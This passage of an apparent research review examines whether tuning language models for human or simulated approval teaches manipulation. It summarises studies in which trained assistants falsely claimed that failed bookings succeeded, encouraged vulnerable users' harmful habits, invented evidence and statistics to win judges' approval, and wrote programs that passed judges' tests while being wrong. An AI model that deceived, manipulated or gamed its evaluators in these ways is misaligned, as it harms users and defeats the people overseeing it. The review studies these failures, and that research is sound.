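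El and Zou and Suh and colleagues both used role-playing models, but the gain appeared to survive with El and Zou's simulated shoppers and vanish with Suh and colleagues' simulated users. This may be because a simulated shopper only has to read two paragraphs and choose, while a simulated user has to behave like a person for several turns, and each unrealistic reply takes the conversation further from one a real user would have. A result from Suh and colleagues fits this explanation. When they tested assistants with their realistic simulator, the assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as conversations grew longer. When they tested with a role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same.

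If that explanation is right, tuning on prompted characters should work better for a fixed advertisement than for a sales chatbot. But the evidence for a difference is weak. The plausible ranges for people are about 47% to 55% in one experiment and 53% to 59% in the other. These overlap slightly even before allowing for El and Zou's repeated products, and the tasks were very different.

### Manipulation learned from simulated feedback

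The clearest examples of manipulation learned from simulated people come from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study that did not include real people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the situations tested.

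In one training situation, the user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another situation, users described a harmful habit they were tempted by, and the assistant learned to encourage those who would reward it.

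Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users in this second situation reward good advice. The assistant still learned to encourage the others, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved properly with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect, and using another language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

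These results show what a model learns if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulation. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in general, but argue that they are plausible for a minority. The result with 2% of users requires only a minority, though the assistant must also be able to recognise who is in it. The simulated vulnerable users came with background descriptions written to imply that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real people may give fainter clues, so an assistant that relied on the simulated clues could pick out the wrong users or none.

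The false booking depends much less on the simulation being accurate. It works because neither the simulated user nor a real traveller can see the error. An assistant could learn this lie from a simulation that was wrong about almost everything in human psychology. The simulation left out the later moment when the traveller finds that there is no ticket. Whether real ratings would discourage the lie depends on whether people give them before or after that moment.

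## Does tuning for human approval make people easier to mislead?

People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers commonly use a reward model in place of a human judge. The chatbot learns from the reward model's scores through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual data are pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices through

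probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so if people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that accurately predicts their preferences has to score the wrong answer higher.

### Fooling the reward model and fooling people

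Tuning misleads people only when a bad answer scores well because the reward model correctly predicts that people will fall for it. A bad answer can also score well because the reward model misjudges what people like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites an example, a program that learned to write summaries by maximising an automatic score and produced barely readable text. Anyone who saw those summaries would have rejected them.

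The earlier model of a score as real effect plus error can show the difference if the effect on people is split in two:

S = Q + B + E

Q is the quality of the answer, B is approval that people give it by mistake, and E is the reward model's error in predicting people's approval. Suppose the three are independent and follow bell curves, and a search keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts. Each then contributes to that draft's expected lead over the average draft in proportion to its variance. The table gives the expected gains for some invented standard deviations.

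| Case | Standard deviations of Q, B and E | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in mistaken approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 2, 1, 2 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Same task, perfect model of people | 2, 1, 0 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Hard task, drafts of similar quality | 0.5, 1, 2 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

When the reward model predicts human approval more accurately, the winning draft is better but also more misleading. Reducing the mistaken approval would take judges who make fewer mistakes. The problem is worst on tasks so hard that the drafts barely differ in quality. On those tasks, about four-fifths of the extra approval is undeserved.

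### Wrong answers that more people accept

Wen and colleagues tested whether tuning language models for human approval makes human judges easier to mislead. They used two models of about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023, so the effect sizes can't be used to predict those for current chatbots.

One model answered questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A human judge saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 judges were experienced readers and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The other model wrote programs. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

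The researchers trained the question-answering model separately on two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The other had learned from ratings that people gave, with no time limit, to arguments about passages like these.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated the human judges. In a pilot study, judges had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts. This was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct (0.49).

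The table compares people's judgements of each model before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

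Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column includes only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems the model could solve don't affect it.

After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, judges choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. They could probably read less than a third of the passage in three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. People with much more time would presumably do better, but many chatbot users are also in a hurry.

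The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten judges and the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). The rates at which judges accepted wrong answers are based on about 100 problems per comparison. If one person judged each answer, the margin of error on each increase is around 13 percentage points.

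The judges' comments suggest how training made the wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One argument started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer and the arguments were more consistent. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics.

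The trained model's programs often passed the tests that judges wrote, which were not used in training. They were also harder to read, so judges relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. This is a clear case of transfer, because training had exploited the rule's reliance on a few easy tests and the judges relied on a few easy tests too.

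### What training on correct answers shows

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. They then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. Judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So the models must have become misleading because of what the imperfect rewards favoured, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

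For the question-answering model, though, the new reward didn't depend on the argument. Its arguments were unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as rejecting the answer. The comparison is therefore between rewarding persuasive arguments and not rewarding arguments at all, and it doesn't show what would happen if the reward came from judges who checked each argument carefully. The comparison for programs is cleaner, because both rewards applied to the whole program and differed only in how thoroughly it was tested.

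Ratings made without a time limit didn't help, perhaps because the reward model wasn't given the passage. According to the paper's list of training data, its inputs were only the question, the possible answers and the argument. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, however carefully the original raters checked.

The same list omits the passage from the question-answering model's own inputs. If the model never saw the passage, it could do little except guess and invent support, and the result would apply less to chatbots that can read the document they are discussing. But the paper also describes the model picking misleading fragments from the passage, which is hard to reconcile with the omission. The programming experiment doesn't have this problem, although it used a hand-written rule instead of a learned reward model.

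### A reward model trained on changes of mind

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model that predicted changes of mind rather than approval. Their three experiments, which ended in May 2025, tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues. There were 76,977 participants in the UK, counting people once for each experiment they took part in. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

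The researchers trained the reward model, a copy of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how people's opinions had changed. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict the final change in opinion from the conversation up to that point. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising the examples.

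In the later experiments, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that a reward model scored highest. The headphone seller used the same method with a model prompted to act as a customer. The reward model was a much better stand-in for a real person because it was trained on records of people in the same kind of conversation.

Without such tuning, two open Llama models had a persuasive effect of 7.3 points, and selecting replies in this way added 2.32 points. The researchers randomly assigned people to conversations with or without selection, so the increase can be attributed to the selection. With it, the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model was at least as persuasive as the standard August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

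Advanced commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. If so, a good stand-in for human readers adds little to a model that already writes consistently persuasive text, unless the search also makes the drafts more varied.

Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, the model trained on successful replies also did poorly. A conversation may have succeeded because the listener was receptive, and imitating it doesn't make the next listener receptive. A reward model learns from the same noisy records, but it also learns from conversations that failed.

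Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points and added 1.15 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different instructions to the models, conversations tended to be about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional claim. At that rate, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point increase in persuasion. Either the selected replies also persuade people in some other way, or the rate is different for those replies.

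The false claims may have been a by-product. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. But the instruction to fabricate reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people. The experiments measured support for policies, not whether participants believed the false claims.

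Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more. The March 2025 version shifted people's views 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers believe the versions are the same size and differ in their later training. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about that training to show whether human approval played a part. Still, ordinary product development seems able to change persuasiveness and accuracy more than this deliberate attempt to tune for persuasion did.

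### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative sentences didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds, so counting them may miss the harm from tuning. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative cues, and in another they told it only not to deceive.

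A second language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for cues, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet people were no more likely to change their minds about a policy, or to act on their views, when the researchers had asked for cues.

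Telling the model to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing views about an investment and reverse more people's preferences between health supplements. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so these results don't show whether more frequent cues were responsible.

People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations that disparaged other groups or made them doubt their environment. These associations don't show what effect each cue had. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped persuade them. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of associations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

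The eight cues do not include invented quotations or statistics, so a filter based only on the cues could pass many of the arguments that misled the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Penalising the cues during training might also teach a model to avoid obvious pressure without making it any less misleading.

Counting manipulative cues in simulated conversations is another source of error. Akbulut and colleagues found more cues when simulated participants replaced real ones, which they attribute to differences in how the two behave. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users could overestimate how often it would try to manipulate real people. However, the experiments varied the model's instructions and not its training, so they don't show whether tuning for approval makes manipulative cues more common.

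### Does heavier tuning mislead people more?

The best-known measurements of heavy tuning come from a 2023 study by Gao and co-workers, which used a large reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled data for smaller reward models. The researchers then tuned text to score well on the smaller models and checked how the large one scored it.

At first, both scores rose. With enough tuning, the large model's score peaked and then fell, although the small model's score was still rising. This is called overoptimisation. For a search that keeps the best of n drafts, the large model's score roughly followed

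gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from ordinary drafts, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would be about 0.94 for the best of 12 drafts, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.02 for the best of a million. With larger reward models, the score rose higher before it fell.

The "true" quality in this experiment was also a model's score, so the curve shows how the scores of two models diverge. It doesn't show when people would begin to disapprove of the text, or whether they would be misled before then. If the large model had learned to give high scores to the same false arguments that people approve of, text that exploited this weakness would have looked like a real improvement.

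Measuring the curve in people would require assigning different groups to models with different levels of tuning. Wen and colleagues compared models only before and after training. Hackenburg and colleagues chose from 12 replies in one experiment and 20 in another, but the two experiments also used different models. The amount of selection also barely changed, since the best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average only about 15% further above the mean than the best of 12.

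Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came closer by testing people on text from three successive stages of training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, modified so that it rarely refused requests, on text from conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed people's opinions more.

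In the experiment, 835 American participants each read texts on ten political issues from one of the three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The average change in attitude was 0.103 after the conspiracy stage, 0.178 after the model had learned to imitate persuasive arguments and 0.185 after the last stage. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but given the margin of error, the true second increase could be about 0.06, nearly as large as the first.

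This seems to contradict the political experiments in the UK, where imitation added almost nothing and a preference for more persuasive text helped. The models' different starting points may explain part of the discrepancy. Imitating good arguments could easily improve a model just trained on conspiracy websites, but might do much less for an ordinary chatbot. The results are also odd because GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones (0.055 and 0.056), while similar models persuaded people in other experiments.

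The stages that Dalmiere and colleagues compared used different training methods, so the experiment can't show what more of the same tuning would do. Heavier tuning could eventually protect people, if it exploits the reward model's errors so much that the text looks strange. A developer who watched human ratings would probably stop before then, at the version people approved of most. That version could still contain more convincing mistakes than an earlier one, because raters who missed the mistakes would still rate it highly.
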